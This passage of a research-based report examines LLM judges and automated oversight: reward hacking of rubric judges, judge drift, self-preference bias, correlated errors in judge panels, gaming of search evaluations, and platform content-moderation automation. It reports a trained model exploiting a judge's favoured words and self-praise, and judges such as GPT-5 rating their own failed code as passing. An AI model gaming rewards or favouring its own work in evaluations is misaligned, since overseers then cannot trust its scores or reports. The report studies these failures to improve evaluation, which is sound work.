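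OpenAI doesn't say what produced the Nerdy reward. It could have been a prompted language model, a reward model trained on human preferences, or something else, so the case isn't evidence that AI feedback causes more drift than human feedback.

It's better evidence about who notices, because at every stage someone using the chatbot raised the matter first, and software then measured it or found the cause. Both steps were necessary, since a researcher's memory of a few goblins doesn't establish that anything has changed. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* described a similar hunch. A writer heard ChatGPT swear unprompted, colleagues had noticed it too, and a search turned up two Reddit threads. Without a count, nobody can tell whether the model had changed or a few people had shared similar experiences.

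An experiment with known causes shows how a judge's small preference can become a habit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with two LLM judges. One scored each answer against a rubric. The other checked only for a feature that the researchers had chosen, such as certain words or praise of the answer itself, and returned 1 if it was there and 0 if it wasn't:

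reward = rubric score + 0.5 × feature bonus

When the model exploited favoured words or self-praise, the reward kept climbing while the rubric score levelled off or fell. A developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going well. On an instruction-following dataset, the model began exploiting the favoured words at around step 116 and self-praise at around step 478. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, so ordinary learning reinforced them from the start. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model took longer to learn that it raised the reward.

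The model never developed the habit in two of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. The planted preference was also a fairly large bonus, which made the two scores easy to tell apart. In ordinary training, a single number combines the judge's preferences with its assessment of quality.

### When the judge changes too

A company that tracks its chatbot with an LLM judge will sooner or later replace the judge, and then its scores can move for two reasons:

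change in average score = change in the answers + change in the judge

Suppose the new judge scores answers four points out of 100 higher than the old one did. If the chatbot's answers get worse by four points, the graph stays flat and the team misses the decline. The graph rises by four points if the answers stay the same, and the team thinks the chatbot has improved.

Shifts of this size are common. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark student essays in Portuguese and English. The models included five pairs of an older and a newer model, and in every pair the two differed in how severely they marked, by up to 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. If a school had made that 133-point switch between one year's essays and the next, its students' writing would have appeared to get much worse. Correlation with human marks was a poor indicator of such differences.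 It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for every model, although the harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points. Measures of exact agreement did better, changing along with severity in four of the five pairs.

Newer judges aren't reliably stricter or better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) gave the same machine-learning research proposals to old and new versions of three open models. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, while the new Gemma showed no clear shift on the main set of proposals. The new Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If a funder had used it to pick the top 30%, more than half of the selection would have changed.

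Mistral's comments were still specific to each proposal, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. But it no longer gave different scores based on what it found. The same version could still tell good computer code from bad, so testing it on code wouldn't have revealed the problem with proposals.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If the new judge is uniformly harsher or more lenient, a team can adjust the scores. If it ranks the items differently, no adjustment will recover the old order, and the team has to score everything again. If it gives nearly everything the same mark, the team shouldn't use it. About 200 test calls were enough to distinguish these cases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that successive releases of one commercial model, MiniMax,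 brought no reliable improvement in judging, which is another reason to test before upgrading.

A judge can also change without anyone choosing to replace it, because users can fix the name of the model they call but don't control the system that serves it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) found an effect in all eight runs with a GPT-4o evaluator in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June, under the same dated model name. The paper attributes the difference to a silent update, though this is an inference from outside the company. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports drift in a Claude model whose maker says it doesn't alter the weights or configuration behind an existing name. One component of the model's yes-no bias halved while another stayed exactly the same, so a single summary figure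 could have hidden the change.

The judge's agreement with people can fall even if the judge stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that users may start asking different questions, or the company may change its policy, so that a prompt that suited last year's cases suits this year's less well.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed model

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a way to separate the two causes. Before monitoring begins, people label a fixed set of items, called anchors. While the judge scores new answers from the chatbot, it also rescores one of the anchors at regular intervals. The anchors and their human labels never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the labels changes, the judge must have changed. If the scores on new answers fall while that gap stays the same, the chatbot is more likely the cause.

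Li tested this on two real changes to a judge. The first was a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised scores by only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1. The method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs. The second was a stricter scoring prompt, which also set off false alarms about the chatbot. The method identified the judge as the source in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative is to rerun an ordinary significance test each time a new score comes in. Because each rerun is another chance for a false alarm, this approach raised one in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

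If the judge and the chatbot change at about the same time, the method attributes the alarm to the judge, because an alarm from a changed judge isn't trustworthy. The team then has to investigate the chatbot separately. The anchors also cover only the cases that somebody thought of when the monitoring began. If users move on to new kinds of request, the judge may do badly on those while its scores on the anchors stay steady.

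Maintaining anchors takes far less human work than rating every answer. In Sunkavalli's study, re-marking the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five judge changes, and detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays. Human raters drift too, and examiners have long used similar checks on them.

### What can automated tests find?

Tests for drift that somebody has anticipated are already good. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a test with 30 questions about whether a model seeks more power or resources than it needs and 30 about whether it accepts human oversight, each in six wordings, plus 35 harmful requests. An LLM judge classified the answers. Kaplan first compared two samples from the same unchanged model to measure chance variation, then deliberately caused drift by training two small models on subtly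 harmful medical advice. The test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

The judge doesn't have to be perfect for this. If it overrates the model by some amount b, the error cancels out when the same judge scores the model before and after:

(after + b) − (before + b) = after − before

The cancellation fails if the judge has changed in the meantime, or if it can't detect any of the change in the model.

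Two of Kaplan's results show the risk of relying on one overall number. In a preliminary run that covered seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score didn't move, although two of the seven had clearly shifted. One of the models, which could reason before answering, seemed unaffected even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, but with reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A company that tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed a change that some of its customers might encounter.

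Li found a similar problem in monitoring. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected a drop in quality on a single topic. One that tracked each topic separately did, but somebody has to define the topics beforehand.

Kempf and colleagues, who counted the Gemini tables, looked for changes that nobody had specified. They gave two versions of a model the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group as a claim, such as that one version uses more tables. A judge then checked the claims on 500 new prompts. Besides the tables, the method found more mathematical notation in the new Gemini. In another model, which the researchers had trained on risky financial advice, it found the harmful advice and a drop in average answer length from 496 tokens to 68.

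This comes close to what an attentive rater does when comparing notes on two versions, and a company can run it before every release. The method failed on a model trained to assume that the user was a woman, because few of the 1,000 prompts drew answers that showed the assumption. It might also have missed the early goblins, because answers to ordinary prompts without the Nerdy setting would have contained few of them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead compares models' internal representations, which could reveal tendencies that rarely surface in answers, but outsiders who can only send prompts to a model can't make that comparison.

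OpenAI avoids unrepresentative prompts by using real conversations. Its method, called deployment simulation, takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's replies with ones written by the new model, and searches these for new kinds of failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a study of GPT-5.4 that looked at categories of behaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. The simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts.

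The method still depends on replaying enough conversations and on an auditor sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them. GPT-5.4 was also the model in which staff and users noticed the larger rise in mentions of goblins. Replayed conversations would presumably have contained many of them, but an auditor searching for misconduct has little reason to report a playful metaphor.

Another OpenAI method relies on users who already notice problems. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes having a reasoning model read users' responses in real conversations to detect when the chatbot has done something wrong and work out what it was. This could have picked up the complaints about overfamiliarity in November 2025 without anyone having to report them. It would probably have helped less before the GPT-4o launch, when the users in the A/B test were enjoying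 the flattery.

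## Why does it matter that humans and models make different mistakes?

A second check only helps if it catches errors that the first one misses. Before the GPT-4o launch, the offline tests and the A/B test both missed the model's flattery, so running both gave OpenAI little extra protection. A check can be accurate on average and still miss most of a particular model's errors.

Suppose a policy makes errors in 100 of 1,000 outputs. A human reviewer who misses 20% of them leaves 20. The company then replaces the reviewer with an LLM judge that also misses 20% of errors in general, measured on outputs from many different models. But this judge shares the policy's blind spots. It misses 60% of this policy's errors and leaves 60:

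errors left = errors made × share of those errors that the check misses

The reviewer and the judge would have scored equally well on an agreement test that used other models' outputs. The company would have to test the judge on this policy's own errors to see the difference.

A second judge with the same blind spots would still leave nearly 60 errors. A mediocre human reviewer, who misses 40% of errors regardless of what the judge missed, would cut the 60 to 24. The example ignores false alarms, which can also cause problems, but it shows why adding a less accurate check can help more than adding another copy of a good one.

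### Measuring shared mistakes

It's harder than it looks to tell whether two models make the same mistakes, because good models agree a lot simply by being right. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on about 81% of them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that allows for this, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

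CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The measure uses multiple-choice questions. For each question, the researchers multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If every question has m options, and the models give the right one average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, it is:

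expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

Suppose there are five options and both models give the right one an average probability of 0.8. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65. If their observed agreement is 0.79, CAPA is 0.14 / 0.35, or 0.4. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher values mean more similar mistakes. Unlike an older measure, CAPA doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

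Goel and colleagues had nine models judge various models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions, without a reference answer. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, since capable judges resemble other capable models, which answer more questions correctly. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen2.5 model correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama scored 51%.

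The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend. If it continues, a company that switches to a better judge may get fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will be ones its policy also makes. The evidence is correlational, though, and comes from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old.

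### Do current judges still favour their own answers?

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test for self-preference with eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. The paper compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so the quality of the answer cancels out.

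All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers nearly three places higher than the other judges did. The two Qwen models almost never came first in any judge's ranking, but they too ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. The effect shrank slightly when the judges were told who had written each answer, so hiding names isn't much of a remedy. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

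Physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whose rankings were closer to the truth. It also can't detect a mistake that all eight judges share, because it only compares them with one another. For example, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. The longer answers may have been more complete, or the judges may all have overrated length.

Models used as judges also favour answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight families without letting any judge rate its own output. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Accounting for human quality labels didn't reduce the effect, but accounting for how predictable the judge found the text reduced it by 61%, which suggests that judges partly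 reward familiar wording. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were modestly lenient towards models in their own family, but this didn't substantially change how the models compared.

A model can favor its own work even when the criterion is precise. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) asked judges to read computer programs and decide which tests each would pass, then compared their verdicts with the actual test results. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, yet it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself. This is an extreme version of the judge in the opening example, which does well in general but badly on one model's errors. Most other judges showed a much smaller effect, and on a test of following simple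 instructions, only two showed a statistically significant one.

GPT-5's failures may also have been harder to spot, since a strong programmer fails mainly on difficult problems. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) argues that this kind of difficulty explains much of what researchers call self-preference. The researchers took questions on which a judge's own answer was worse than a competing model's, and replaced the judge's answer with a similarly poor one from a third model. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answer an average probability of 39% of being the better one, only 7 percentage points more than it gave another model's worse answer. When the researchers applied this control to the results of four earlier studies, only about half remained statistically significant.

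The remedy for a judge's errors depends on their cause, even though the cause doesn't change how many get through. If the judge favors its own style, a company could replace it with an unrelated model of the same ability. If the judge misses an error because it would have made the same one, the company needs a reviewer who has knowledge the judge lacks.

### The dispute over search results

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued for several years about the different mistakes humans and models make. At TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, people read passages and decide how relevant each one is to a query. Organisers use these judgments to rank the competing systems. The work is slow, and a language model can do it cheaply.

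The case for replacing the assessors is strong. In TREC's 2024 evaluation, Upadhyay and colleagues compared rankings based on human judgments with rankings from Umbrela, an LLM tool. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.89, so the rankings disagreed on about one pair in 18. Having people help the tool didn't improve agreement, and the researchers concluded that automatic judgments could replace fully manual ones. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites similar results, including evidence that models generally do better than crowdworkers.

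Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, accept the overall correlation but reject the conclusion. Weak systems are easy to tell apart, which raises the overall tau. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, so the two rankings ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. Agreement matters most among these top systems, because researchers mostly use such rankings to show that a new system beats the best existing ones. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since people had judged only 27 queries.

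Their deeper objection is that judging relevance and ranking search results are the same task. A tool that scores passages for an evaluation could equally well sort them for a search engine. To demonstrate this, they entered a system that used GPT-4o's relevance judgments as its last ranking stage. It came fifth in the automatic assessment and 28th in the human one.

That entry was a deliberate attempt to game the evaluation, but honest developers also have a good reason to use the technique, because it works. Another entry, which re-sorted an ordinary search engine's results with an LLM judge, rose from ninth to fourth place in the human assessment. Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if everyone did this by re-sorting every system's results with Umbrela's scores and then evaluating them with the same scores. Tau among the top 60 systems dropped from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top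 five it was −0.40, so the automatic ranking was closer to the reverse of the human one. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela but only between 0.68 and 0.72 with human judgments.

Human scores showed that the systems had improved, but the measure was no longer useful for comparing them. RLAIF is similar when the model that supplies the rewards also evaluates the finished policy. A high score then partly reflects that training worked, and is weaker evidence that people would like the answers.

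*LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) describes how this could happen to a whole field without anyone cheating. Researchers validate a judge on existing systems, most of which don't contain such a judge. Developers then build judges into their new systems because this improves them. The judge then evaluates systems unlike the ones it was validated on, so the old agreement rate no longer applies.

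Dietz adds that a judge can only distinguish systems by qualities it knows enough to recognise as relevant. Suppose one search engine finds a recent court ruling that overturns the usual answer to a legal question, and another finds five well-written pages giving the usual answer. A judge that doesn't know about the ruling, and gets no hint that it matters, may give the second engine the higher score. As systems learn to satisfy everything the judge can check, their scores bunch together at the top, even if some systems are much better than others. Dietz presents this as an argument that still needs testing. If it is right, the limit would apply even to a judge that had nothing in common with the systems.

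Dietz's claim that human judgment can't be built into a system in the same way needs some qualification. A reward model trained on human labels is an attempt to do that, and policies learn to exploit it. But a developer can't build in a person's future judgment of an answer that nobody has seen yet. Dietz therefore wants fresh human judgments in every round of evaluation instead of a single validation.

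Other results suggest that the automatic judgments are good enough for some purposes. *NormasTCU* (2026), a paper on a Brazilian Portuguese search dataset, found them usable for comparing systems on measures that give more credit for ranking relevant documents near the top, but not on measures that only count how many of the first ten results are relevant. It also suggests that a model may provide a stable baseline when a project can afford only one human annotator.

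### Faults that the user pointed out

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) comes close to testing Dietz's claim. The study took good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming and maths, and made four flawed versions of each, one for each kind of fault, giving 2,000 flawed answers. One kind of fault removed a crucial detail, so that an instruction to delete inactive users from a database, for instance, became an instruction to delete all users.

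Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each flawed answer twice, once with a simulated user's message explaining how to fix the fault and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fault repaired without feedback | 86.3% | 42.7% |
| Fault repaired with feedback | 95.6% | 77.9% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without feedback | 37.8% | 34.3% |
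| Judge preferred the revision made with feedback | 27.2% | 51.2% |
| Judge declared a tie | 35.0% | 14.5% |

Feedback helped both Qwen and Gemini repair more faults, but the judge preferred Gemini's revisions made without feedback more often than those made with it. This wasn't always a mistake, because in most cases both of Gemini's revisions had fixed the fault, and the one made without feedback might have been better in other ways. The researchers then looked only at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault. In those cases, the judge chose the repaired answer 80.9% of the time for Qwen but only 54.6% for Gemini. The judge was much more capable than Qwen, so it could spot many of the faults Qwen had missed. It was closer in ability to Gemini and seems to have overlooked more of the same faults that Gemini did.

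A further test supports this explanation. Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, and Gemini picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time for faults it could fix unaided, and 72.2% of the time for faults it had fixed only with feedback.

Revisions made with feedback changed the content more often, while those made without it made more changes to style, which the judge tended to favour. When an original answer and its corrupted copy differed only in the fault, the judge preferred the original at least 96% of the time. It did worse when there were other edits around the fault, as there usually would be in practice.

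The researchers also tried this with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Feedback again raised the repair rate, from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen, and the judge again tended to prefer the revisions made without it. These repair rates are less reliable, because the model that decided whether each fault was fixed agreed well with a human check on the planted faults (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24).

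The study doesn't show that human raters would have chosen better. The researchers tried having people compare the revisions but found it too difficult, because the answers were long and required expertise in many subjects. A message from someone who already knew what was wrong did help. A user can know this from having just run a faulty command, without being a better judge than the model. A company that used the judge's preferences to decide whether to keep collecting complaints might have stopped.

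### Would a mixed panel of judges help?

The most common response is to take a majority vote among several judges from different companies. This reduces self-preference, because only one judge is likely to favour any given answer as its own. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families was at least as accurate as its members and less biased towards their own outputs, though some bias remained.

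A vote does much less about mistakes that most of the judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth from its size, k, and the average correlation between its members' errors, r:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli had nine model judges from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, an infinitely large panel would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges.

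Kohli used the same formula to estimate that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. People also share mistakes, including some that models make, so a human panel isn't fully independent either. The answer most people gave was treated as correct, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

The gap looks wider in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

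Newer and better judges don't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
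| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The first panel's members came from three companies, yet they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A panel that mixed strong and weak models had the most independent votes, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better than those three, by 71.3% to 68.0%, but that difference is small for a sample of that size.

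Counting every vote as separate evidence can also mislead a team about its own results. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of comparisons, this method made one system look significantly better than another when a test that counted each item once showed no such difference.

Switching to a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that models built specifically for judging, including one from a second vendor, made errors correlated with those of ordinary LLM judges. Shared training is one possible cause. Another is that the rubric relied on unstated conventions that the human raters followed and the judges did not.

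A panel of different models is therefore a reasonable way to stop one model from favouring itself, but the panel's unanimous approval is only weak evidence that an output has no errors. A company could measure how weak by having people label a sample of its policy's outputs and counting how many of the errors every model on the panel missed.

### Reference answers and tools

A reference answer can do more because it gives the judge outside information. Krumdick and colleagues found that a human-written reference brought GPT-4o's verdicts much closer to human ones on questions it had answered wrongly. In the feedback study, the model that judged whether a planted fault had been fixed was given the intended fix, and it agreed well with people. If a capable person wrote the reference, the judge mainly has to compare two texts rather than answer the question itself.

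This restores most of the independence, but only for what the reference covers. A reference that lists the right command for the database question will expose a missing condition in the answer. It won't help if the answer also recommends an unsafe backup procedure that the reference's writer never considered. The reference also has to contain something the judge couldn't have worked out alone, and Dietz concedes that people are finding such references increasingly hard to write. If a model writes the reference, the evaluation may only show that two models agree.

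Tools can be even more independent. A program that runs code returns the same result whoever wrote the code and however familiar its wording is. In the experiment by Pombal and colleagues, running the tests would have caught every failure that GPT-5 missed when judging its own programs. A company that can run the code has little reason to ask a judge to predict the result.

A model that writes both the code and its tests can make the same mistake in both. Suppose a model misreads a request to charge customers on the last working day of the month and writes code for the last calendar day. If it also writes the tests, they will probably check for the last calendar day, and the code will pass. The code would fail a test written by the person who made the request. Tests written by people can also pass code that falls short. METR's maintainers would have rejected many fixes that passed SWE-bench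 Verified's tests, which people had written.

Fact-checking tools probably fall between references and running code. A search can address the knowledge limit that Dietz describes by finding a ruling the judge has never seen. But a model usually decides which claims to check, writes the query and interprets the results. Clarke and Dietz also cite evidence that text written to deceive a model can make it rate an irrelevant passage as relevant. If the search engine ranks its results with a similar model, the judge may never see the page that would have corrected it.

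## What happened when platforms automated content moderation?

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent many of their human reviewers home because of the pandemic and relied more heavily on software. Few companies would do this just to learn what their reviewers had been catching. Because YouTube and Facebook kept publishing quarterly figures, the following months are the closest thing to a natural experiment in automated moderation. The software was much cruder than today's language models, though, and the two companies used it differently.

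### YouTube in 2020

YouTube's software normally flagged videos and sent them to people, who decided whether to remove them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers found every quarter that millions of flagged videos did not break its rules. With far fewer reviewers, the company could either act only on the videos they had time to check or let the software remove videos by itself.

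A classifier, a model trained to recognise one kind of content, gives each video a score, and the company chooses the score above which it acts. A low threshold catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. If a person checks every alarm, the false ones only waste the reviewer's time. Without that check, the company takes down videos that broke no rules. YouTube chose to catch more violations anyway, especially in violent extremism and child safety, where it knowingly accepted lower accuracy.

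| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Videos removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports 5.6 million removals in the first quarter, and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) reports 6.1 million. YouTube wrote that removals had more than doubled, which fits the lower figure.

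Appeals go to human reviewers, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, so the last row shows how often people reversed a removal after the video's creator appealed. Between the two quarters, appeals rose by 159,000 and reinstatements by 120,000. If the usual kinds of appeal succeeded at the same rate as before, about three in four of the additional appeals succeeded.

We can't work out the overall error rate from these figures, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. YouTube also mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties against a channel) for videos that no person had reviewed, so some creators had less reason to appeal. According to a YouTube help page, the company stopped counting appeals against milder measures, such as age restrictions, in June 2020, so the figures may not be fully comparable with earlier ones.

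The jump in successful appeals reflects both YouTube's decision to remove more content and the limits of its software. Still, Tubefilter (2020) reported in September that YouTube was bringing back more human reviewers. YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, had told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", and that YouTube relied on trained people for nuanced decisions about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment.

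### Facebook in 2020

The table shows how many pieces of content Facebook acted on, usually by removing them. The number rose in some categories and fell in others.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
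| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

The figures come from the company's quarterly reports and from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). Facebook's hate speech removals more than doubled, which doesn't fit Tubefilter's description of Facebook as erring towards removing less and YouTube as erring towards removing more.

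In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Guy Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity, attributed the rise in hate speech removals to better automation in languages including English, Spanish and Burmese (Rosen, 2020). He attributed the falls in both Instagram categories to having fewer reviewers. People reviewed this material and also helped improve the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies. One person's decision about a new image can therefore lead to many removals, which may partly explain why the numbers fell so steeply.

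The recovery supports this explanation. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reports that the Instagram figures returned to roughly their earlier levels in the third quarter. Review capacity was still below normal, but the company gave human reviewers the most sensitive material first.

Not every fall had this cause. Actions against suicide and self-injury content on Facebook itself fell from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, and then to 911,000 in the second, but reviewers only went home in March. These counts of removals also depend on how much people post and on what the pandemic led them to post about. Meta later revised some of its 2020 figures, including those for suicide and self-injury on Facebook, according to its *Corrections and adjustments*.

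The loss of reviewers also made it harder to know how well the software was working. Facebook normally estimates the prevalence of violating content, or how often people see it. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) says that the shortage of reviewers affected these estimates, and it has none for violent and graphic content that quarter. Actions against such content on Facebook had fallen by 10 million, and nobody could tell whether users were seeing more of it. The company also couldn't always offer appeals, so it had fewer complaints to learn from. It still found some mistakes on its own. Gizmodo notes that Facebook restored 533,000 posts removed under its terrorism rules, apparently without processing a single appeal.

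### What carries over to language models

The classifiers of 2020 learned each category from large numbers of human-labelled examples. When a policy changed, the company had to collect new examples and retrain the classifiers. With a language model, the company can put the new policy in the prompt, and the model has already learned far more about ordinary speech before any moderation training. Older tools sometimes struggled with satire and changes in everyday language, as heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) points out. Language models should do better at both, so YouTube's 50% reinstatement rate is a poor guide to how often people would reverse a current model's removals.

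The 2020 episode shows what else depended on reviewers. YouTube and Facebook both said that reviewers' decisions were necessary for training the software. Facebook's prevalence estimates also suffered without reviewers. Comparing the software's decisions with the reviewers' on the same posts would not have revealed this, and a better model would need the same kind of measurement.

### Meta replaces its reviewers

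In May 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, said that language models were beginning to perform beyond humans "for select policy areas" (quoted in WYSU, 2025). On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems across its apps and rely less on outside vendors. These vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* notes that Meta employs thousands of contractors to review content and didn't say how many it would cut.

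In Meta's early tests, automated systems caught some things that reviewers had been bad at noticing. One system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. Another recognised an account takeover from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which might seem harmless to a reviewer. A system for detecting adult sexual solicitation found twice as much violating content as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

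If these results hold up, the systems help Meta do a job that this report has so far mostly credited to people. But the results come from Meta, which chose which tests to describe and gave no comparable list of failures. The systems also had assigned targets, such as scams and stolen accounts, much like the OpenAI agents that did well at finding broken programming tasks when told to look for them.

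According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares an AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before putting the system to use. It hands over the work only when the system has consistently outperformed existing methods, then tracks accuracy and watches for unexpected changes. People still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account.

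On 25 June, the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of the review requests that Meta would otherwise have sent to people. For some types of content, Meta planned to cut human review by more than 90% by the end of the year. The takeover of the first half almost certainly happened in 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Tech), in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), summarises the same report as saying that it happened "this year", and Meta was still calling its more advanced systems an experiment in March 2026.

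Four people familiar with the plans told the newspaper they expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and cites better quality. Both could be reasons, since a model might make slightly fewer mistakes and cost much less.

### What does "13% fewer mistakes" cover?

Meta's main evidence for better quality is that, on average, its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and find 10% more actual violations. The company gave both figures in June and repeated them in November as the results of its latest tests.

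A platform can avoid wrongful removals simply by removing fewer posts, or find more violations simply by removing more. The models did better on both measures, which suggests that they distinguish violations from harmless posts better than the reviewers did, at least on the posts tested.

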